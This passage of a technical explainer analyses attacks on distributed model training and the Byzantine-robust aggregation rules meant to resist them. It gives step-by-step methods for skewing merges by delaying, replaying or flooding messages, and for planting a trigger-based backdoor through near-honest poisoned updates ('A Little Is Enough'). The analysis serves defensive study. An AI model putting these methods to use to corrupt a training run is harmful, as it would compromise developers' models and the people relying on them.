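The cap is stricter when $q$ is larger. With four sites, one site's total weight is at most 0.35 when $q = 11$, but it can reach 10.25 when $q = 1.1$, more than ten times the combined weight of all four sites' first updates. A small $q$ lets fast sites contribute more, which is the reason for training asynchronously. Otsuka and colleagues trained fastest at $q = 1.1$, but their test had no attackers.

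Earlier proofs for asynchronous methods avoided the problem of flooding by assuming either a known maximum delay for most workers or a limited fraction of malicious updates. An attacker can break either assumption by sending more updates, because each one creates a new model version and makes everyone else's work staler. Throttle's guarantee doesn't depend on either assumption. Zeno++ instead checks updates against trusted data that the server holds.

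In tests on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, 5 of 25 clients were malicious and sent between a third and 94 percent of all the updates. Throttle was more accurate overall than the earlier methods. But it reached only about 60 percent accuracy against an attack called Empire, which pushes against the honest gradient, while two older methods that use momentum reached 94 and 96 percent.

Throttle also makes dropping messages more harmful. A round ends only when every worker has reported, so an attacker who cuts off one site can keep the round open forever. Each further update from the other sites then counts for less. With $q = 2$, once a site has sent 20 updates in the round, its next one has a weight of about one millionth. The model would hardly change, even though the machines would keep running. A time limit on each round would prevent this.

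### Changing who counts in Decoupled DiLoCo

Flooding doesn't work against Decoupled DiLoCo, because the syncer takes one copy of a fragment from each learner per merge. But an attacker can change which learners the syncer includes and how much weight it gives them.

The syncer leaves out any learner whose status message arrives after the grace window. An exchange may last two training steps. If each step takes five seconds, and reaching the quorum and synchronizing take five seconds together, that leaves at most five seconds for the grace window. An attacker can exclude a site from the merge by delaying its status message by a little more than that. The message is easy to pick out, even on an encrypted link, because of its small size and regular timing.

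The minimum quorum is usually one, so if an attacker delays the updates from every site but one, that site supplies the whole merged update. If the attacker has also compromised that site, they control the merge completely. A robust aggregation rule wouldn't help, because it would have no honest updates to compare with the bad one.

Merging one learner at a time can damage the model even when no site is compromised. In the Decoupled DiLoCo Team's test without a grace window, most merges included only one learner, and the average score on vision tasks was 25.7, compared with 37.0 with the window. But the eight learners took turns, so the test doesn't show what happens when an attacker shuts out the same site every time.

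A compromised site can also gain merge weight by overstating its token count. Doubling the reported count quadruples the weight, which raises the site's share of the total from 50 to 80 percent with two equal learners, and from 25 to 57 percent with four.

Even without a site's key, an attacker may be able to raise its weight by delaying messages. Suppose a learner processes $b$ tokens per step and last received a certain fragment $s$ steps ago. Its weight for that fragment, tokens squared divided by steps, is

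$$w = \frac{(bs)^2}{s} = b^2 s$$

Normally $s$ is about 24, because every fragment comes back every 24 steps. An attacker could hold back everything the syncer sends to this learner but let the learner's own messages through. They would also have to let the small acknowledgment packets pass, or the connection would close. After nine missed fragments, $s$ is about 240 and the learner's weight is ten times normal. With four learners, this one would have 77 percent of the total weight, even though it reported its counts honestly.

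The learner with this extra weight is also the most out of date. Write $\Theta_{\text{old}}$ for the last version of the fragment it received, $\Theta_{\text{now}}$ for the syncer's current version and $\theta_m$ for the learner's own. The syncer computes the outer gradient as

$$\Theta_{\text{now}} - \theta_m = (\Theta_{\text{now}} - \Theta_{\text{old}}) + (\Theta_{\text{old}} - \theta_m)$$

The last term is the learner's own work. The term before it is everything the merges have changed in the meantime. The syncer steps against the outer gradient, so it undoes part of the merges' progress.

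Nobody has tested this attack, and *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* does not discuss hostile messages in its main text or appendices. The design sends learners through a recovery process after a long interruption, but in this attack the learner is still running and reporting normally. Operators might notice the backlog of undelivered messages.

Engineers could add a check quite easily, because every message already includes a vector clock, a list of the latest step that the sender knows of for each machine. The syncer could use this to detect that a learner had heard nothing from it for 240 steps, and give that learner a weight of zero.

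### Replaying and reordering

Replaying an old update does more damage when the outer optimizer uses momentum. Take DiLoCo with four sites and $\beta = 0.9$, and look at a single parameter. Early in training each site's outer gradient for it is 1.0, and later it is 0.1. The attacker records one site's early update and substitutes it for that site's current one. The average becomes

$$\frac{1.0 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1}{4} = 0.325$$

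instead of 0.1, an error of 0.225. In the same round, this error moves the parameter by $\alpha \times 1.9 \times 0.225 \approx 0.43\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the outer learning rate. Momentum adds $0.18\alpha$ in the next round and $0.16\alpha$ in the one after, and the total approaches $2.25\alpha$. An honest round moves the parameter by $1.0\alpha$ in total, so a single replay has more than twice the effect of a normal round. If the attacker replays the same update in every round, the parameter ends up moving 3.25 times as far per round as it should. This assumes that later training doesn't push back.

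In Decoupled DiLoCo the learners send weights instead of differences, so the harm from a replay grows with the age of the message. The syncer subtracts the old fragment from its current one, so the resulting outer gradient covers all the progress since then. Suppose this gradient is 20 times as long as normal and those from the other three learners are normal. For most of the model the syncer averages lengths separately from directions, so the merged update is $(20 + 3)/4 = 5.75$ times its normal length, and part of it points back toward the old weights. The paper doesn't give the outer momentum, but if it is around 0.9, most of the effect would again come in later rounds.

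Reordering matters less. When a server waits for all the updates before averaging them, their order affects only rounding. In Decoupled DiLoCo, the risk lies in the messages sent back to the learners. If a learner receives an older version of a fragment after a newer one, the published algorithm replaces the newer version with the older. The design assumes channels that deliver messages in the order they were sent, which prevents this within one connection. A learner can also prevent it by rejecting any version older than the one it has.

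### Refusing old updates

Packet counters stop an attacker from resending recorded packets, but they don't prevent every delay or duplicate. If an attacker holds back a packet for an hour, it is still new to the receiver and its counter is still valid. Counters also don't detect a duplicate update sent in different packets. If the training software resends an update whenever it gets no acknowledgment, an attacker can drop the acknowledgment and make the software send a second copy in new packets with new counters. The network card accepts both copies, and the server may apply the update twice. Counters can also fail after a restart if a machine loses their values but keeps using the same key.

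The training software therefore has to check freshness itself. The sender puts the following details into the same authenticated message as the update:

| Detail covered by the tag | What the receiver can refuse |
|---|---|
| Run and restart number | Updates from another run, or from before a rollback |
| Round and fragment | An update meant for a different merge |
| Sender | One site's update passed off as another's |
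| Base version | An update computed from weights that are too old |
| Step and token counts | Counts that belong to a different update |

The syncer then accepts only one update per sender, round and fragment. It can ignore an identical second copy. If a second update differs from the first and both have valid tags, something is wrong at that site or with its keys. The learners need matching checks on the weights they receive. All of this adds perhaps a hundred bytes to a one-gigabyte fragment.

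The restart number is easy to forget, but a round number alone doesn't rule out replays. When operators go back to a checkpoint from round 9,000, the run passes through round 10,000 a second time, and an update recorded the first time would have the right round number. Decoupled DiLoCo also replays some messages on purpose. Its checkpoints include messages that were still in transit, and the syncer processes them again after a restart so that the system doesn't get stuck. The syncer should accept those messages only from the checkpoint, not from the network.

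The base version and the counts work best together, because the syncer can use the base version to estimate how many steps a learner has taken since. It can then reject impossible counts and limit the weight of a learner that has fallen behind. Decoupled DiLoCo sends the counts and the fragment in separate messages, so engineers would have to link each fragment to its counts. A compromised site can still report false values within these limits, but it can no longer quadruple its weight by doubling its reported token count.

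Every update needs a deadline. The syncer should measure it on its own clock, starting when it requests the fragment. After the deadline, it treats the update as missing, so a delay can do no more harm than a drop. But a deadline also makes it easier to exclude an update, because the attacker only has to hold the message until time runs out. A longer deadline makes this harder but slows the run.

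These checks cannot restore a cut connection, but operators can lay fiber along separate routes and decide in advance how many sites must take part (the quorum). With five sites and a quorum of four, an attacker can stop the run by cutting off two. With a quorum of one, the run continues until all five are cut off, but an attacker can leave a single site to train the model alone. A company that fears tampering is probably better off with the higher quorum, because a stopped run can resume from good weights.

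Operators can also look for sites that miss merges suspiciously often. Decoupled DiLoCo already keeps an "event tape", a log of the messages between machines, each learner's token counts and every failure. Engineers can use it to work out which learners took part in each merge. If a site is often late while its machines are healthy, it may have a bad link, or someone may be holding back its messages.

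## How do Byzantine-robust aggregation rules work?

A robust aggregation rule replaces the plain average with a calculation that a few wrong updates can't pull far from the average of the honest ones. It doesn't depend on keys or knowing which workers are bad, so it can limit the damage even when a compromised server or a faulty chip sends wrong numbers with a valid tag. Operators decide in advance how many bad workers, $f$, the rule should tolerate out of $n$ workers in total.

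This section uses one example throughout. Five workers each send a value for one parameter. The four honest workers send 1.0, 1.2, 0.9 and 1.08, which average 1.045, and the bad one sends −10. The plain average of all five values is −1.164.

### What a rule has to guarantee

Ideally a rule would output the honest average, but it can't do so reliably without knowing who is honest. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, ask for something weaker. Write $\bar{x}$ for the honest average and $V$ for the honest spread, the average squared distance of the honest updates from $\bar{x}$. A rule $F$ is $(f,\kappa)$-robust if

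$$\lVert F(x_1,\dots,x_n) - \bar{x}\rVert^2 \le \kappa V, \qquad V = \frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\ \text{honest}} \lVert x_i - \bar{x}\rVert^2$$

whichever $f$ workers are bad and whatever they send. The number $\kappa$ is the robustness coefficient, and smaller is better. In the example $V$ is 0.0121. The plain average has a squared error of 4.88, about 400 times $V$, and the attacker could make it as large as they liked by sending a larger number. No rule can give this guarantee if half the workers are bad, because the bad half could then pass for the honest one.

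For the best rules, $\kappa$ is at most a constant $C$ times the fraction of bad workers, which gives

$$\lVert F(x_1,\dots,x_n) - \bar{x}\rVert^2 \le C\,\frac{f}{n}\,V$$

Such a rule returns the exact average of the honest updates when $f$ is zero, and its worst-case error grows gradually as $f$ rises. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) had already proposed a guarantee of this form, using the squared distance between pairs of honest updates, which averages about $2V$.

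### Coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean

The coordinate-wise median sorts the $n$ values for each parameter and takes the middle one, or the average of the middle two if $n$ is even. In the example the sorted values are −10, 0.9, 1.0, 1.08 and 1.2, so the median is 1.0. It would still be 1.0 if the bad worker had sent −10,000. The rule needs $n \ge 2f+1$ so that honest values are in the majority and the median can't lie outside their range.

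The trimmed mean also works one parameter at a time. It drops the $f$ largest and the $f$ smallest values and averages the rest. With $f = 1$ it drops −10 and 1.2, and the result is

$$\frac{0.9 + 1.0 + 1.08}{3} \approx 0.993$$

This rule also needs $n \ge 2f+1$, or nothing would be left to average. A bad value can survive the trimming only if it lies within the range of the honest values. When a bad value survives, the rule has dropped $f$ values at least as large, and at most $f-1$ of those came from other bad workers, so at least one honest value is at least as large. By the same argument, at least one honest value is at least as small.

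### Geometric median

Handling each parameter separately can produce an update unlike any worker's. If three honest workers send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the average is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), but the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), so the model doesn't change.

The geometric median treats each update as a single point and finds the point $v$ with the smallest total distance to all of them:

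$$v = \arg\min_{v} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert x_i - v\rVert$$

For the three workers above, this gives one-third in every entry, the same as the average. With a single parameter, it is the ordinary median, which is 1.0 in the running example.

The rule is robust because the distances in this sum aren't squared. Each update pulls on $v$ with the same force however far away it is, and $v$ settles where the pulls cancel. A worker that sends −10,000 pulls no harder than one that sends −10. If honest workers are in the majority ($n \ge 2f+1$), the bad ones can't drag $v$ arbitrarily far away.

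No formula gives the answer directly, so programs approximate it in steps. A common method starts with the plain average as its first guess. At each step, it weights every update by one divided by the update's distance from the current guess, then takes the weighted average as the next guess. In the example, the guesses go from −1.164 to about 0.39, 0.86 and 0.94, and then more slowly toward 1.0.

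### Krum, Multi-Krum and Bulyan

Instead of computing a middle point, a rule could pick one worker's update and use it unchanged. Blanchard and colleagues showed that two bad workers can together defeat a rule that picks the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. Suppose five honest workers send 1, one bad worker sends −100 and the other sends −15.8. The average of all seven is about −15.8, and the value nearest the average always has the smallest total squared distance, so the rule picks the second bad worker's update.

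Blanchard and colleagues' own rule, Krum, counts only near neighbors:

1. For each update, compute its squared distance to every other update.
2. Add up the $n-f-2$ smallest of these distances. The sum is the update's score.
3. Output the update with the lowest score.

With five workers and $f = 1$, each score covers the two nearest neighbors.

| Value | Two nearest values | Krum score |
|---|---|---|
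| 1.0 | 1.08 and 0.9 | 0.0064 + 0.0100 = 0.0164 |
| 1.08 | 1.0 and 1.2 | 0.0064 + 0.0144 = 0.0208 |
| 0.9 | 1.0 and 1.08 | 0.0100 + 0.0324 = 0.0424 |
| 1.2 | 1.08 and 1.0 | 0.0144 + 0.0400 = 0.0544 |
| −10 | 0.9 and 1.0 | 118.81 + 121.00 = 239.81 |

Krum picks 1.0. It needs $n \ge 2f+3$, so tolerating one bad worker takes at least five workers in total. For any bad update, there are at most $f-1$ other bad updates, so at least $n-2f-1$ of the neighbors in its score are honest. The condition makes that at least two. Krum therefore picks a bad update only if it lies close to some honest ones.

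Blanchard and colleagues' proof also requires the true gradient to be long compared with the noise, which is the typical distance between an honest worker's gradient and the true one. By their formula, the true gradient must be at least 4.2 times as long as the noise with five workers, one of them bad, and about 21 times as long with 100 workers, ten of them bad. Gradients shrink as training approaches a minimum, so the guarantee eventually stops applying.

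Multi-Krum averages the $m$ updates with the lowest scores. With $m = n-f = 4$ it averages the four honest values in the example and gets 1.045, exactly the honest average. Blanchard and colleagues proved a result for a slower version, which runs Krum $m$ times and removes the winner each time. They left the simpler one-pass version as an open problem. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, gave the first proof that it is robust, for any $n$ above $2f$ and $m$ up to $n-f$. (They count one more neighbor than the 2017 paper does. With that change, Krum would pick 1.08 in the example, with a score of 0.0532 against 0.0564 for 1.0.)

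Rules that compare whole updates can miss a large error in one entry when there are many parameters. Suppose honest updates typically differ by 0.001 in each of a billion entries. The distance between two of them is then $0.001 \times \sqrt{10^9}$, or about 32. A bad update that matched the honest average everywhere else could be wrong by more than 20 in one entry and still be no farther from the honest updates than they are from each other.

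El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault designed Bulyan in 2018 to close this gap. It applies Krum repeatedly, moving the update Krum picks into a selected set until the set holds $n-2f$ updates. Then, for each parameter separately, it averages the $n-4f$ selected values nearest to their median, which removes the single extreme entry. Bulyan needs $n \ge 4f+3$, or at least seven workers to tolerate one bad one, so it can't run on the five values in the example.

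### Centered clipping

Ordinary clipping does nothing about an update of normal length that points the wrong way. Karimireddy and colleagues clip each update's distance from a reference vector $v$ instead, usually the output of the previous round. With a clipping radius $r$, one step is

$$v \leftarrow v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - v)\,\min\left(1, \frac{r}{\lVert x_i - v\rVert}\right)$$

Each worker can move the result by at most $r/n$ per step. If the reference is 0.9 and $r$ is 0.3, the five differences from the reference are 0.1, 0.3, 0, 0.18 and −10.9. Clipping changes the last to −0.3, so the differences sum to 0.28 and the output is $0.9 + 0.28/5 = 0.956$. Repeating the step brings the output to 0.97.

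The radius is hard to set in theory. If it is very large, the rule becomes a plain average, and if it is close to zero, the output stays at the reference. But Karimireddy and colleagues trained image classifiers to good accuracy with radii from 0.1 to 1,000, and found that one step per round was enough. Their proof applies only when at most 10 percent of workers are bad, and it has a constant of 4,000, which they did not try to improve.

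Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026), in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, found a much better constant by setting the radius automatically. At each step they set it to the distance from the reference to the $2f$-th farthest update, and they divide the sum by $n-f$ instead of $n$. In the example, three steps from 0.9 give 0.97, 0.988 and 0.992, approaching the trimmed mean. They point out that centered clipping approximates the Huber estimator of 1964, which penalizes small distances by their square and large ones only in proportion to their size.

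Centered clipping processes each update separately, so a server can add updates as they arrive. Otsuka and colleagues proved that a robust rule of this kind must have outside information, such as a reference. This is because if all the honest workers send the same $x$, the output must be $x$ whatever the bad worker sends, so the bad worker's term in the sum must be constant. Without a reference, the rule treats every update the same way, so the honest workers' terms would also be constant and the output couldn't change with $x$.

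### Comparing the guarantees

The last column of the table gives proven upper limits on $\kappa$ for 100 workers, ten of them bad. The formulas for Krum and Multi-Krum come from Bareilles and colleagues, and the others come from Gaucher and colleagues.

| Rule | Workers needed | Result in the example | Limit on $\kappa$ ($n=100$, $f=10$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | Tolerates no bad worker | −1.164 | None |
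| Coordinate-wise median | $2f+1$ | 1.0 | 5.1 |
| Geometric median | $2f+1$ | 1.0 | 5.1 |
| Trimmed mean | $2f+1$ | 0.993 | 1.3 |
| Krum | $2f+3$ | 1.0 | 6.6 |
| Multi-Krum, $m=n-f$ | $2f+1$ in the 2026 proof | 1.045 | 2.6 |
| Bulyan | $4f+3$ | Needs seven values | Not given |
| Centered clipping, automatic radius | $3f+1$ | 0.993 | 0.29 |
| Best possible | $2f+1$ | – | 0.125 |

A coefficient of 6.6 allows the output to be 2.6 times as far from the honest average as a typical honest update is, while a coefficient of 0.29 allows it to be about half as far as a typical honest update. These are upper limits, so a rule with a larger coefficient may still be as good in practice.

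Bareilles and colleagues also found lower bounds on $\kappa$ by constructing bad cases. In one case for Krum, 49 honest workers send 1, while the other 41 honest workers and the ten bad ones send 0. Krum outputs 0, although the honest average is 0.54, so its $\kappa$ is at least 1.2. Krum's worst case is therefore provably worse than that of clipping with an automatic radius.

If ten honest workers send −1, eighty others send 0, and ten bad workers send just under 1, Multi-Krum discards the ten honest workers at −1, because they are slightly farther from the eighty at 0, and keeps all ten bad ones. Its $\kappa$ is therefore at least 0.5, and it is known to be at most 2.6. Krum's is between 1.2 and 6.6. Because these ranges overlap, nobody has yet proved that Multi-Krum has the better worst case here, although it does better in most experiments.

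None of these coefficients depends on the number of parameters $d$, but the honest spread $V$ does, because it adds up the differences in every entry. If each entry varies independently with variance $\sigma^2$, then $V = d\sigma^2$, although honest updates differ by only about $\sigma$ along any single direction. According to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022), the best estimators that use this fact have an error of about $\sigma\sqrt{f/n}$, while the coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean can be worse by a factor of $\sqrt{d}$ if the noise has no other helpful properties. For 12 billion parameters, that factor is about 110,000. Karimireddy and colleagues object that such estimators are impractical for large models because their computing time grows with $d^2$.

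### The price when nobody attacks

Operators pay for a robust rule in every round, including the vast majority in which nothing is wrong.

One drawback of robust rules is extra noise. Averaging $n$ independent honest gradients divides the variance of the noise by $n$. Krum outputs a single worker's gradient, so with 100 workers its output has about 100 times the variance of the average, and it wastes 99 percent of the computation spent on gradients. Multi-Krum avoids most of this waste. The median uses every worker's value, and its variance is 57 percent higher than the average's when there are many workers and the noise is normally distributed. With ten bad workers in 100, the trimmed mean drops a tenth of the values at each end, which raises the variance by only about 6 percent.

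Adding workers reduces this extra noise for the median and trimmed mean, but it doesn't remove the bias that appears when honest updates are skewed. Karimireddy and colleagues give the example of a distribution with density $3x^{-4}$ for $x \ge 1$, where most values are close to 1 and a few are very large. The mean is 1.5 and the median is about 1.26. A server that takes the median of a million such values still gets about 1.26, so training moves too little in that direction every time.

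They then showed the effect in training, using a version of MNIST in which each digit was half as common as the one before. Sixteen honest workers each computed gradients on one image at a time. With Krum, the coordinate-wise median or the geometric median, the model learned only the two most common digits, and its accuracy stalled at about 75 percent, their share of the data. Gradients from rarer digits looked like outliers, so the rules ignored them. Accuracy did not stall at 75 percent with the trimmed mean or centered clipping.

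A batch of one image is an extreme case. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, calculated how the error depends on $b$, the number of training examples per worker. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the error of the coordinate-wise median is

$$\frac{f}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{b}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nb}} + \frac{1}{b}$$

The last term comes from skew. The trimmed mean doesn't have this term, but its proof needs stricter assumptions about how often very large gradients occur. With 100 workers, ten of them bad, and $b = 100$, all three terms are 0.01. Raising $b$ to 10,000 reduces the first two to 0.001 and the skew term to 0.0001.

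A data center's update covers a lot of text, so most of the skew should cancel out before the rule is applied. The exceptions are likely to be parameters that matter only for rare material. If a rare word appears in only one of five sites' data in some round, the other four may send zero for that word's embedding, making the median zero. Karimireddy and colleagues likewise advise caution with the median and Krum for language tasks, where heavy-tailed gradients are common, but consider them adequate for ordinary image recognition with large batches.

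### The error that always remains

Suppose four workers send 0 and one sends 1, and operators know that one of the five may be bad. The honest workers' average is 0 if the bad worker sent 1, and 0.25 if it sent 0. The rule receives the same five numbers in both cases, so it has to give the same answer.

The guarantee forces that answer to be 0, because in the first case the honest workers agree exactly and $V$ is zero. In the second case the squared error is then 0.0625 and $V$ is 0.1875, so $\kappa$ can't be less than one-third. The same argument for any $n$ and $f$ gives

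$$\kappa \ge \frac{f}{n-2f}$$

Allouah and colleagues proved that no rule can beat this limit. Of the four basic rules they analyzed, only the trimmed mean has a coefficient that shrinks in proportion to $f/n$. The coefficients of Krum and both medians never fall below a fixed positive value, however small $f/n$ becomes, unless the server first mixes the updates. The next section covers mixing.

Whether the error lasts through training depends on why the honest workers disagree. Each computes its gradient on a random batch, so some of the disagreement is noise. In the example, noise would make a different worker send the 1 in each round. If the same worker sends it every time, that worker is either an attacker or an honest site with unusual data.

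A rule that looks only at the current round can't tell these situations apart. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that any method that ignores which worker sent what in earlier rounds keeps an error forever. A bowl-shaped loss $\mu x^2/2$, whose gradient is $\mu x$, shows how it arises. If attackers hiding in the noise shift the combined gradient by $s$ in every round, training stops where $\mu x + s = 0$, and the loss there is

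$$\frac{s^2}{2\mu}$$

instead of zero. Attackers can make $s^2$ about as large as $(f/n)\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the gradient noise. The flatter the bowl (the smaller $\mu$ is), the more damage the same shift does.

Methods that keep a record for each worker, such as momentum, can remove this part of the error. Honest noise averages out over many rounds but an attacker's steady push doesn't, so the record can expose the push. This works only if the same workers stay bad. Karimireddy and colleagues note that no method can avoid the error if the set of bad workers can change every round. An attacker on an unprotected network could change the set by altering a different site's message each round. Authentication with separate keys for each site prevents this, unless the attacker can break into several sites.

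Memory doesn't help when honest sites have different data, because their gradients differ in the same way every round. Let $G^2$ be the largest spread $V$ that the honest workers' gradients can have when each worker uses all its data, so that there is no sampling noise. Allouah and colleagues proved that after $T$ steps of training with a robust rule, the squared length of the honest gradient at the best point found is at most $4\kappa G^2$ plus a term that shrinks like $1/T$. The $4\kappa G^2$ term doesn't shrink with more training, and no algorithm can guarantee an error much below $(f/n)G^2$. A company can make $G$ small by shuffling its data evenly across its sites, but it can't do this if the sites hold different languages or different countries' records.

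Operators can also make the honest updates more alike. Li, Xiao and Skoglund (2025), in *Coded Robust Aggregation for Distributed Learning under Byzantine Attacks*, do this by giving the workers overlapping data. They split the data into $M$ parts and give each worker $r$ of them, arranged so that any two workers share $r^2/M$ parts. With 16 parts and four per worker, each pair has one in common. Every worker sends a weighted sum of the gradients from its parts, and the server applies an ordinary robust rule. In both their proof and their simulations, the error falls as the overlap grows, even when the set of bad workers changes at random in every round. The method repeats computation, since with 16 workers each one processes four parts instead of one.

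### Robust aggregation as training with inexact gradients

Early papers made different assumptions about noise and measured robustness differently, so their results were hard to compare. Researchers have since largely settled on a few closely related guarantees. Bareilles and colleagues sharpened $(f,\kappa)$-robustness by assigning each rule the smallest $\kappa$ for which the guarantee holds. They then showed that a supposedly tight earlier analysis of Krum was not tight.

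Gaucher and colleagues go further and remove the attackers from the mathematics altogether. They assume that the spread of the honest gradients is at most $G^2 + B^2\lVert g\rVert^2$, where $g$ is the honest average and $B$ measures how much the disagreement grows when gradients are large. (Here $G^2$ covers only the part that stays when $g$ is zero.) The output $\tilde{g}$ of any $(f,\kappa)$-robust rule then satisfies

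$$\lVert \tilde{g} - g\rVert^2 \le \kappa G^2 + \kappa B^2 \lVert g\rVert^2$$

This is the definition of an inexact gradient, one with a fixed error plus an error in proportion to its length. Mathematicians have studied training with such gradients for years, for reasons unrelated to attackers, and their theorems now apply directly. For bowl-shaped losses, for instance, ordinary gradient descent converges if $\kappa B^2 < 1$, and it ends with an excess loss of at most

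$$\frac{\kappa G^2}{\mu\,(1-\kappa B^2)}$$

With a good rule and few enough bad workers, this matches the best that any algorithm can achieve, up to a constant. Gaucher and colleagues found that surprising, because the calculation doesn't use information about which worker sent what. The result applies only to gradients without noise. With noisy gradients, a method still needs memory to reach the lowest possible error.

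The same approach also produced faster algorithms. In one, the server does extra computation between exchanges, using a loss it can evaluate itself, for instance on a small dataset of its own, so workers communicate less often. Adding acceleration, a technique related to Nesterov momentum, can reduce the number of exchanges further, but the accelerated versions tolerate fewer bad workers. The experiments used a simple linear classifier on MNIST, and the proofs assume bowl-shaped losses, so neither provides much evidence about large language models. Allouah and colleagues' result does cover losses of other shapes.

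The condition $\kappa B^2 < 1$ is hard to meet in DiLoCo, because outer gradients from different learners are nearly perpendicular. Suppose one of the $n$ workers is bad, and the honest workers' outer gradients have equal lengths and are exactly perpendicular. The honest spread is then $n-2$ times the squared length of the honest average, so $G = 0$ and $B^2 = n-2$. The smallest possible $\kappa$ for one bad worker is $1/(n-2)$, which makes $\kappa B^2$ equal to 1. The guarantee then permits an error as long as the honest average, so a rule that output zero in every round would satisfy it. Adding more workers doesn't change this. Real outer gradients have some direction in common, and a rule can do much better than its worst case, but the guarantee alone gives a DiLoCo run very little protection.

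## How do attackers get past robust rules, and what repairs exist?

Robust rules discard or shrink updates that lie far from the others, so an attacker can get past them by staying close. Suppose four honest workers again send 1.0, 1.2, 0.9 and 1.08, which average 1.045. If the bad worker copies the lowest honest value instead of sending −10, the two copies of 0.9 each have a Krum score of 0.01, and the next lowest score is 0.0164. Krum therefore outputs 0.9, which is 14 percent below the honest average. Krum's guarantee allows an error of this size because it only limits the squared error to a multiple of the honest spread.

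One such error hardly matters, but the attacker can push in the same direction every round. After $T$ rounds, pushes of size $b$ add up to $Tb$. The noise in honest updates changes direction from round to round, so its total grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$. If each push is one-tenth the size of the noise in a single round, the total push overtakes the total noise after 100 rounds.

### "A Little Is Enough"

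Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, worked out how far a group of bad workers can shift every parameter without standing out. Their attacker controls either the workers themselves or only the messages between the workers and the server. In each round, the attack has four steps:

1. The attacker takes the updates that the corrupted workers would honestly have sent, and uses them to estimate the mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of each parameter $j$.
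2. To control the median, the $f$ bad values need some honest values beyond them, so that together they form a majority. That takes $s = \lfloor n/2 + 1 \rfloor - f$ honest workers.
3. Assuming that honest values follow a normal distribution, the attacker finds the number $z$ for which about $s$ honest workers lie more than $z$ standard deviations above the mean.
4. Every bad worker sends $\mu_j + z\sigma_j$ for every parameter.

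Baruch and colleagues give an example with 50 workers, 24 of them corrupt. A majority is 26, so $s = 2$. They look up the $z$ that has a fraction $(50-2)/50 = 0.96$ of the normal distribution below it, and get 1.75. This is too high, because the two supporters have to come from the 26 honest workers, not from all 50. A reviewer quoted in NeurIPS's *A Little Is Enough* (2019), the conference's published reviews, gives the condition as

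$$\Phi(z) \le \frac{n-f-s}{n-f}$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the fraction of the distribution below $z$. For the example this is $24/26 \approx 0.923$, and $z$ is about 1.43. At 1.75, two or more honest values would lie beyond the bad ones only about 28 percent of the time. The mistake does the attacker little harm, though. When fewer than two honest values lie beyond the bad ones, the median is still at least as high as the second-highest of the 26 honest values.

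Baruch and colleagues experimented with 51 workers, at most 12 of them corrupt. With 12, the corrected formula gives a $z$ of only 0.36, but shifting the parameters by 1 or 1.5 standard deviations still did a lot of damage. Twelve corrupt values on one side pull the median toward them even if they are too far out to become the median. Bulyan also narrows the 51 updates to 27 before averaging, and all 12 corrupt ones may be among those 27.

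A CIFAR-10 classifier with about a million parameters reached 59.6 percent accuracy without an attack. When a fifth of the workers shifted every parameter by one standard deviation, the classifier lost 66 percent of that accuracy with Krum, 52 percent with Bulyan and 45 percent with the trimmed mean. It lost only 28 percent with the plain average, because averaging diluted the shift to a fifth of a standard deviation. With Krum, which can adopt a bad update whole, the classifier lost a third of its accuracy when just 5 percent of the workers were corrupt.

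To plant a backdoor, the attacker trains a copy of the model on examples with a trigger. A penalty keeps each parameter close to the honest mean, and the attacker then clips any value still more than $z\sigma_j$ away. Baruch and colleagues used $z = 0.2$ and 12 corrupt workers. Their trigger was a bright square in the corner of an image, meant to make the model answer "0". The table gives accuracy on normal images and the percentage of triggered images on which the backdoor worked.

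| Rule | Normal, MNIST | Normal, CIFAR-10 | Backdoor, MNIST | Backdoor, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, plain average | 96.1 | 59.6 | – | – |
| Plain average | 96.0 | 59.1 | 36.9 | 7.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 95.3 | 55.6 | 100 | 80.7 |
| Krum | 95.2 | 52.5 | 100 | 95.1 |
| Bulyan | 95.3 | 51.9 | 99.9 | 84.3 |

The plain average did best here too, but only because the shift was so small. When Baruch and colleagues raised $z$ to 1 on MNIST and gave the backdoor more weight in training, the backdoor worked every time against the plain average, and normal accuracy was still 95.6 percent. On CIFAR-10, the robust rules lost 4 to 8 points of normal accuracy, which might alert an operator who knew what accuracy to expect.

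Another NeurIPS reviewer objected that it was unclear from the experiments whether the corrupt workers could see the honest workers' data. This matters because the attack is supposed to work without that access. Twelve samples are enough for a rough estimate of a mean and a standard deviation, but a single corrupt site would have only its own update to estimate them from.

### Small vectors that point the wrong way

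Training makes progress only if the combined update points at least roughly along the true gradient $g$, meaning that their inner product is positive. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019) pointed out in *Fall of Empires* that limiting the distance between the update and $g$ doesn't ensure this. If $g$ has length 1 and a rule's output may be off by 2, the output can be $-g$. Near a minimum, $g$ becomes short while the noise stays about the same, so the allowed error eventually becomes longer than the gradient.

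In an attack called inner-product manipulation, every bad worker sends $-\epsilon$ times the honest average. The attack works against Krum when $\epsilon$ is small. Suppose six honest workers send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, which average 0.217, and three bad workers send −0.1. Each bad value has a Krum score of 0.0244, while the lowest honest score is 0.0304. Krum picks the value with the lowest score, −0.1, so the model moves in the opposite direction to the honest average.

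A large $\epsilon$ works better against the median. If the honest workers send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 and two bad workers send −4 and −2, the median is −0.1, although the honest average is 0.1.

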